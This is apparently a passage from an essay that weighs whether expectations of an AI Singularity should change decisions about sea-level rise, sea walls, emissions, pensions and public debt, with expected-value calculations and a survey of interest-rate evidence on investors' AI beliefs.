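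Other places to put the water are worse. *Global Sea Level Stabilization-Sand Dune Fixation* (2007) lists dry basins and inland seas below ocean level, including the Caspian region and Egypt's Qattara Depression. Filling all of them would flood cities on the Caspian shore and lower the ocean by only about 5 centimetres, which would offset about 13 years of rise at the present rate. *Energy Considerations for Lifting the Greenland Ice-Melt from the Earth's Gravitational Well* (2017) considers sending meltwater into space. Sending a tonne of water out of Earth's gravity takes about 1,600 times as much energy as raising it onto the Antarctic ice, so offsetting 4 millimetres of sea-level rise a year this way would take around 150 times humanity's current energy use.

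### Taking carbon dioxide out of the air

Removing carbon dioxide from the air addresses the cause of sea-level rise. Lowering its concentration by 75 parts per million would return it to roughly its late-1980s level and would require capturing about 585 billion tonnes.

With today's capture machines, the job would take about 4,680 exajoules, or nearly eight years of the world's energy supply. Spread from 2030 to 2050, it would need almost 40% of today's supply every year. The same energy would pump enough seawater onto Antarctica to offset 4 millimetres of sea-level rise a year for about eighty years. Pumping would therefore compare quite well with capture for a society that cared only about sea level in 2100, but it would do nothing about heat, drought or ocean acidity.

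The full task is larger, because the oceans, plants and soils would release some of the carbon they have absorbed. If they released it in the same proportion as they absorbed it, people would have to remove about twice as much. People would also have to stop or offset new greenhouse gas emissions, which averaged the equivalent of 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from 2015 to 2024.

Plants and soils, as well as machines, can take carbon dioxide out of the air. Patrick Mazza, a reader who commented on Levermann's post, pointed out that soils and plants hold about 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon. Removing 75 parts per million this way would mean raising that store by about 7%. New forests and different farming could provide part of the increase, but trees take decades to grow, no matter how intelligent the people or machines that plant them are.

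Even complete success would not lower the sea quickly. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* estimates that each century above 1.5 °C adds about 40 centimetres to sea-level rise by 2300, and that the sea would keep rising for centuries even if temperatures fell. Qubit reports that the world will probably pass 1.5 °C around 2030, the same date forecast for the Singularity. Removing carbon quickly would shorten the time above 1.5 °C and so reduce the later rise.

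### Reflecting sunlight, slowing glaciers and building walls

Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would work much faster than carbon removal. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet within about a year by the same mechanism. Cooler air would slow the melting of the ice surface and the warming of the ocean, but heat already in deep water would continue to thin some glaciers from below. People would have to keep replacing the particles for as long as the excess carbon dioxide remained.

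Some engineers and glaciologists would rather act on a few dangerous glaciers than on the whole planet. They have good reason to try, because the marine part of West Antarctica could raise the sea by 3.3 metres if all of it were lost, and Frieler and colleagues cite evidence that its retreat has already become irreversible. Johannes Feldmann, Levermann and Matthias Mengel calculated in 2019 that artificial snow could stabilise the ice. News Sniffer's *Manmade Antarctic snowstorm 'could save coastal cities from rising seas'* gives the amount as 7,400 cubic kilometres of seawater over ten years, sprayed over an area two-thirds the size of Scotland. This equals only about 2 centimetres of sea level, a small amount for protection against a 3.3-metre rise. The researchers called the scheme a proof of concept. Pumping the water would take 12,000 powerful wind turbines, and keeping the pipes from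 freezing and perhaps removing the salt would take more energy.

Others have proposed curtains on the sea floor to keep warm water away from the glaciers. In 2025, Martin Siegert and colleagues reviewed this and other proposals for the polar regions, including reflective particles, and judged them infeasible and environmentally dangerous. Their judgment applies to today's engineering and institutions. Superhuman machines might solve the engineering problems, but glaciers react over decades, so it would take decades to learn whether the remedy had worked.

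Coastal walls are the remedy with the longest record, and the one that robots and cheap energy could most obviously speed up. They can be built without any agreement about Antarctica, and they protect the coast as soon as they are finished. But much of southern Florida sits on limestone, which makes it very difficult to build effective levees there. Frieler and colleagues also expect people to build defences mainly where valuable property is at risk, which would leave poor areas and natural coasts unprotected. About 896 million people lived in the low-lying coastal zone in 2020, according to the IPCC, which expects more than a billion by 2050.

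A builder also needs a local forecast. In the projections by Nauels and colleagues, sea level rises substantially more in New York than the global average, while the land around Oslo is rising fast enough that sea level falls relative to it in several of their cases.

### Would the machines arrive too late?

The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder uses climate change to dismiss the Singularity. In *No time for the singularity*, he assumes for the sake of argument that computers will exceed human intelligence within about 25 years and quickly become godlike. He thinks that would be too late, because people have only about a decade to deal with the climate, and "no amount of godlike thinking can reverse the irreversible". He reverses the argument of the 2007 blog post that dismissed the IPCC, and he also asks who cares about the other side's forecast.

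The strength of his objection depends on when the Singularity arrives. If it arrives in 2030, the results of Nauels and colleagues give the objection little support, because emissions between 2020 and 2030 add only about 8 centimetres to sea-level rise by 2300. Waiting until 2050 adds another 21, and waiting until 2090 adds 71. His appeal to thermodynamics is also too strong. No physical law prevents anyone from lifting water onto an ice sheet or removing carbon dioxide from the air, and the calculations above show that a large enough economy could afford both. His case is better for things that energy cannot restore, such as an extinct species or an abandoned city.

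Dan Cole raised the opposite objection in the comments on Levermann's post. He accepted the science and agreed that adapting to the rise would be very expensive, but he saw "no warrant" for assuming that no invention in the next thousand years could change the relationship between atmospheric carbon and sea level. He thought reflective particles were already technically possible, though he noted that people disagreed about whether using them was wise. He also mentioned that Amsterdam has been below sea level for centuries and has not had to abandon the Rijksmuseum.

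Kevin McKinney answered that people can imagine such inventions, but that all of them looked doubtful, especially over the next century, which will probably matter most for the eventual rise. He therefore thought it most plausible to assume no technological rescue. Jan Galkowski stressed scale, since a method has to exist, use little energy and be cheap enough to build across the planet while the world is also trying to end its emissions.

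Levermann replied that Cole should think of cities rather than computer chips. Hamburg, he said, is more than 700 years old and would not be the same city if people moved it or built a three-metre wall around it. He added that 2,000 years was an upper limit on how long the rise would take. Cole answered that he was questioning the complete neglect of technology, not urging faith in it. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that people seventy years earlier could have foreseen little of electronics, antibiotics or satellites. Cole also said that poor farmers on the floodplains of Bangladesh deserved more concern than rich cities, because the sea would reach the farmers first.

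Cole is right about the long run. A figure for the next 2,000 years that holds temperature constant can't be a forecast, and Levermann's own wording allows for people removing the gas later. But Hamburg stayed where it was and the sea kept rising through the seventy years of invention between Schelling's two dates, and McKinney's answer is stronger for anything built this century. As Levermann's reply also suggests, some people would count a walled-in Hamburg as a loss even if better technology kept it dry.

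### What could change by 2050, by 2100 and later

A Singularity in 2030 could hardly change the projected sea level over the next quarter of a century. Even the emissions paths that differ most lead to sea levels only about 5 centimetres apart in 2050, and those paths began to diverge before 2030. A pumping project that reached full size in 2040 would prevent another 4 centimetres of rise. But if robots could build sea walls cheaply in the 2030s, floods in 2050 might cost far less than people now expect, even with sea level exactly as the IPCC projects.

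Sea level in 2100 is much less settled. Ending emissions early could take 40 centimetres off the highest projection, while growth powered by fossil fuels could push the sea towards the top of the range. Cutting emissions alone would not stop the rise, since even on the lowest path, the bottom of the likely range is at least 20 centimetres above today's level. Stopping it would take direct action on the ice or the water. For instance, lifting 10 millimetres of water out of the sea each year from 2050 would lower sea level in 2100 by half a metre. This would need about 4.5 trillion watts before losses, close to a quarter of all the energy people use now. An economy that had grown by 30% a year for two decades could easily supply that, but at the usual 2 or 3% growth, people would probably not choose to do it.

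After 2100 the forecast depends more on people's choices than on anything already in the ocean. The IPCC's ranges for 2300 are 0.3 to 3.1 metres with low emissions and 1.7 to 6.8 metres with very high ones. ICCI's *Today’s Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025) reports that Antarctica's contribution differs little between emissions paths before 2100 but sharply afterwards, and could reach 6 metres by 2300 if emissions are very high and the loss of ice becomes self-sustaining. A civilisation with cheap energy and two centuries could prevent most of that rise, and might bring the sea back down. The Singularity could therefore change the forecasts for 2300, which very few coastal engineers use, more than the forecasts for 2050 that nearly all of them need.

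## Planning when the date is uncertain

Someone who thinks a Singularity is possible but not certain still has to decide what to build. The chance that a Singularity will make a forecast irrelevant lowers the value of acting on that forecast, but by an amount a planner can calculate.

### A sea wall that may become useless

Suppose a sea wall costs 100 and, if no Singularity comes, prevents flood damage worth 300 today (after discounting damage that lies far in the future). Suppose also that a Singularity would make the wall worthless, and call the chance of that p. Then:

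expected gain from building = (1 − p) × 300 − 100

Building the sea wall has a positive expected gain as long as p, the probability that the wall becomes worthless, is below two thirds. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Even if AGI always made sea walls worthless immediately, that probability would leave an expected gain of 80.

More generally, a project pays while p is below 1 − cost/benefit. The limit is one third for a project that returns one and a half times its cost, and 90% for one that returns ten times its cost. Forecasts are cheap compared with walls, so they can be worth paying for even when the wall isn't. For example, a study of local flooding might cost 1 and save 20 by keeping new houses off land that will flood. The town should pay for that study unless the chance of a Singularity that makes it useless exceeds 95%.

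The wall may also stay useful after a Singularity. If it were still worth 60, it would be worth building as long as p was below five sixths, and if it were still worth 100 or more, it would be worth building at any p. It could be worth more than 300 if the Singularity led to a war and the survivors were too poor to build another.

The date matters as well, because a wall protects the town until the day it becomes useless. Suppose the town already floods and the wall prevents damage worth 9 every year. At a discount rate of 3%, that protection is worth 300 (9 ÷ 0.03). A constant chance f of a Singularity each year acts like extra discounting and reduces the wall's value to about 9 ÷ (0.03 + f). The wall still earns back its cost of 100 when f is about 6% a year, even though a Singularity before 2100 is then about 99% likely.

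If all the damage would instead come in 2070, the wall would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a Singularity was below about 2.5%. Expecting a Singularity is therefore a much better reason to ignore distant damage than to ignore floods that have already begun.

### The value of waiting

The proponents' case is strongest as an argument for postponing some decisions about sea-level rise. At 4 millimetres a year, the sea rises about 2 centimetres in five years. That is small compared with the IPCC's likely range for 2100, which is 27 centimetres wide even for very low emissions. By 2031 it should also be clearer whether AI is transforming the economy.

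Suppose the town waits five years and then builds only if the wall still looks useful. Let q be the chance that by then a Singularity has made the wall worthless, or clearly soon will. Waiting saves the wall's cost of 100 with probability q, but the town suffers any flood damage in the meantime. It should wait if 100 × q is larger than that damage. If serious flooding is decades away, the damage is close to zero and even a small q justifies waiting. The town that loses 9 a year would suffer damage worth about 41, so q would have to exceed 41%, or about 32% counting the interest saved by spending later.

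This is a good argument, and a coastal engineer could accept it without believing in a Singularity around 2030. But it works only if five years is long enough to settle the question. In 2031, the Metaculus forecast date for general AI, October 2032, would still be in the future. If the date kept slipping and people kept waiting for thirty years, the sea would be at least 12 centimetres higher. A town can avoid this by choosing now a sea level or a year at which it will build, whatever the AI forecasts are by then. It should also watch construction and energy supply more closely than AI test scores.

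Some decisions can't wait. A port or housing estate may stand for a century, and building it on higher ground at the start costs much less than moving it later. Large flood defences also take a long time to plan. London's Thames Barrier came into operation in 1982, almost thirty years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. A town that postpones its sea wall can still reserve the land and finish the design so that it is ready to build.

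Emissions are the clearest case, because waiting means continuing to emit. Five more years of warming at the present rate would add about 30 centimetres to committed sea-level rise, though people would see only 2 centimetres of rise in that time. Machines might remove the carbon dioxide after a Singularity, but without one, people would have to remove it themselves or live with the result. A coal-fired power station approved in 2026 could then still be running in the 2060s.

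The futurist Jamais Cascio objects that the Singularity is not a sustainability strategy. He is right about emissions, because a strategy has to work tolerably well even if the help expected from the Singularity comes late or never. His objection applies less to a town that postpones building a wall it won't need for forty years and keeps the option to build it later.

### Whether to work on AI or the environment

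In 2010 the mathematical physicist John Baez gave up his research on quantum gravity and began interviewing people to help him decide what to do next. He was worried about a mass extinction, and he asked Yudkowsky what would happen if AI arrived too late to help with such problems.

Yudkowsky replied that the date should not decide the matter and that his own choice didn't depend on it, although his planning implied a median of around 2030. In *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, he said the difference between 95% and 80% of species surviving the century is tiny next to the difference between intelligent life flourishing and dying out. He also argued that millions of people were already working on the environment and practically nobody on making advanced AI safe, so one more person could achieve far more by working on AI.

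This argument is based on larger stakes, and its point about neglect has weakened since 2011 because many more people now work on AI safety. One reader also pointed out that the two problems are not entirely separate, because warming affects human society and so has some influence on the risk of extinction.

Baez called the case "Ably argued!" but accepted only part of it. He wrote in the discussion that the interview had helped persuade him not to do the usual kind of environmental work. He wanted to do something new that used his forty years of mathematics. In April 2011, according to extracts in *What To Do*, he was still committed to his Azimuth Project, an online collaboration on environmental problems. Its most visible part was network theory, a step towards the mathematics he thought people would need to understand complex systems. He admitted that the project might fail, but said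 it was at least unconventional.

Baez also said he might prefer a high chance of doing a small amount of good to a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount. A reader objected that anyone who chooses consistently is maximising the expected value of something, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved. Baez answered that their theorem assumes people can list and rank all their options, which they can't do when changing careers. That is a fair defence of one person's choice, but it would be weaker for a government that funds hundreds of projects and can tolerate many failures.

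The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* suggests three broad scenarios for the development of AI and asks how rapid change would affect the value of near-term and long-term climate research. It also discusses graduate education, how researchers communicate their work, and cooperation with people who work on AI safety. It recommends no single response and does not suggest giving up on the climate.

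A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, when AI may do much of the analysis the student trained for. Some people who expect transformative AI soon would also shift effort from cutting emissions to preparing for disasters that could happen in the next couple of decades. That makes sense for someone who is nearly sure about AI, but anyone less sure would be neglecting emissions that would do lasting damage if the forecast is wrong.

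### Population decline and public debt

Scott Alexander takes the argument much further. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he first uses ordinary projections to argue that falling birth rates are not a catastrophe. Japan's population would fall from 125 million to 70 million by 2100 and China's from 1.4 billion to 800 million, but both countries would still have more people than in the early 1900s. He then says his real argument is that "2100 is not a real year". Unless humanity dies of something else first, he expects a Singularity before then, through AI or genetic engineering for intelligence. He gives only a 5–10% chance that people miss both.

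He argues that a Singularity would make 2100 too strange to speculate about, and that even much smaller technological advances would solve the particular problems being forecast. He doubts that rich countries will be short of workers by 2100, and he thinks parents will be able to choose genes that more than offset any decline in average intelligence.

If all the benefits of a policy came in 2100 and a Singularity would wipe them out, a 5–10% chance of reaching that year without one would justify only policies that return ten to twenty times their cost. But an ageing population needs pensions and care long before 2100. Someone who is 40 in 2026 will turn 65 in 2051, and a Singularity in 2080 would come too late to pay for most of that person's retirement. Alexander himself expects that countries will have to raise the retirement age. He also gives even odds of reaching 2050 without a Singularity,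 which is enough to justify a pension reform that returns three times its cost.

The economist Arnold Kling described a similar bet on American public debt. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he drew up a table of outcomes based on whether the government cut entitlements, such as pensions and health care, and whether AGI succeeded. If output per person in 2025 were more than five times its level when he wrote, the country could pay off its debt "the way someone who wins a million-dollar lottery pays off a car loan". The foundation puts output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and about $70,000 now, far short of a fivefold rise, so a government that had counted on that growth would still owe the money. Cutting entitlements would have been safer for the budget. If AGI had succeeded, the cuts would have been unnecessary, but people would have been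 rich enough to pay for their own retirement. Without AGI, the cuts would have fallen on people who needed the money.

### What interest rates can show

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might reveal whether they expect a Singularity soon. People who expect to be far richer or dead by 2040 have little or no reason to save for it. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates.

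Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to look for signs of two events: AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and AI that causes human extinction. A simple version of the standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

The real rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1%, consumption growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30%, if it were certain, would give 31%. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They caution that these are correlations and that the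 observations overlap. Share prices are harder to interpret, because the prospect of extinction would lower them and the prospect of faster growth could raise or lower them.

In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. Halperin returned to the subject in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* in March 2026. The 30-year real rate had by then reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He thought this counted against 30% growth any time soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth.

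Even a large chance of a Singularity would be hard to detect from interest rates. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and a Singularity would make that payment worthless to its owner, who would either be dead or already have everything. If the chance of a Singularity before then is p, the bond's price falls by a fraction p. The table shows how much this adds to a real interest rate that would otherwise be 1.5%.

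| Chance of a Singularity within 30 years | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 30% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.4 percentage points |
| 90% | 8.1 percentage points |

A rate of 2.75% would therefore fit a chance of about 30%, or about 20% if the rate would have been 2% without AI. Nobody knows what it would have been, and Halperin thinks most of the recent rise probably came from central banks fighting inflation. The strong claim needs near-certainty of a Singularity, and rates at this level are good evidence that investors don't have it. The rates are poor evidence that investors consider a Singularity unlikely, and they don't show whether investors are right.

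Later work has made rates even harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. The simple theory predicts that yields (the interest rates investors earn on the bonds) should have risen if the releases made a Singularity seem closer. But long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

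Under the simplest model, an average release lowered either the consumption growth investors expected, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance they saw of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either effect would be odd for good news about AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the same test. Andrews and Farboodi report that it found yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

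In other models, yields can fall without lower growth. AI might enrich shareholders while most buyers of safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. In Caleb Maresca's version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Howard Kung and James Paron, who discuss the puzzle in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, have proposed with colleagues that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right, and conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

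Companies' spending points more clearly towards rapid growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested about $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. They calculate how productive AI would have to become to justify this investment. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030, yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty makes people want safe assets. The calculation assumes the firms are investing sensibly, but companies in earlier booms often built too much.

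### Growth scenarios from official and company economists

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 article by Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charted American output per person from 1870 to 2050 with several scenarios for the future, including a Singularity. In one scenario, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In another, they cause human extinction. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either much weight, and gave no probabilities. They preferred a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which would make output per person in 2050 only a few thousand dollars higher than the historical trend of about 1.9% a year. These were their own views, not the bank's.

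In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Governor Michael Barr also planned for more than one future. In one scenario, people adopt AI gradually, mainly to help with work they already do, and in another it brings profound change.

Economists at the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, allow for much faster growth. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled three scenarios to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year. That is only half the rate in Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI, but it would quadruple the economy in ten years.
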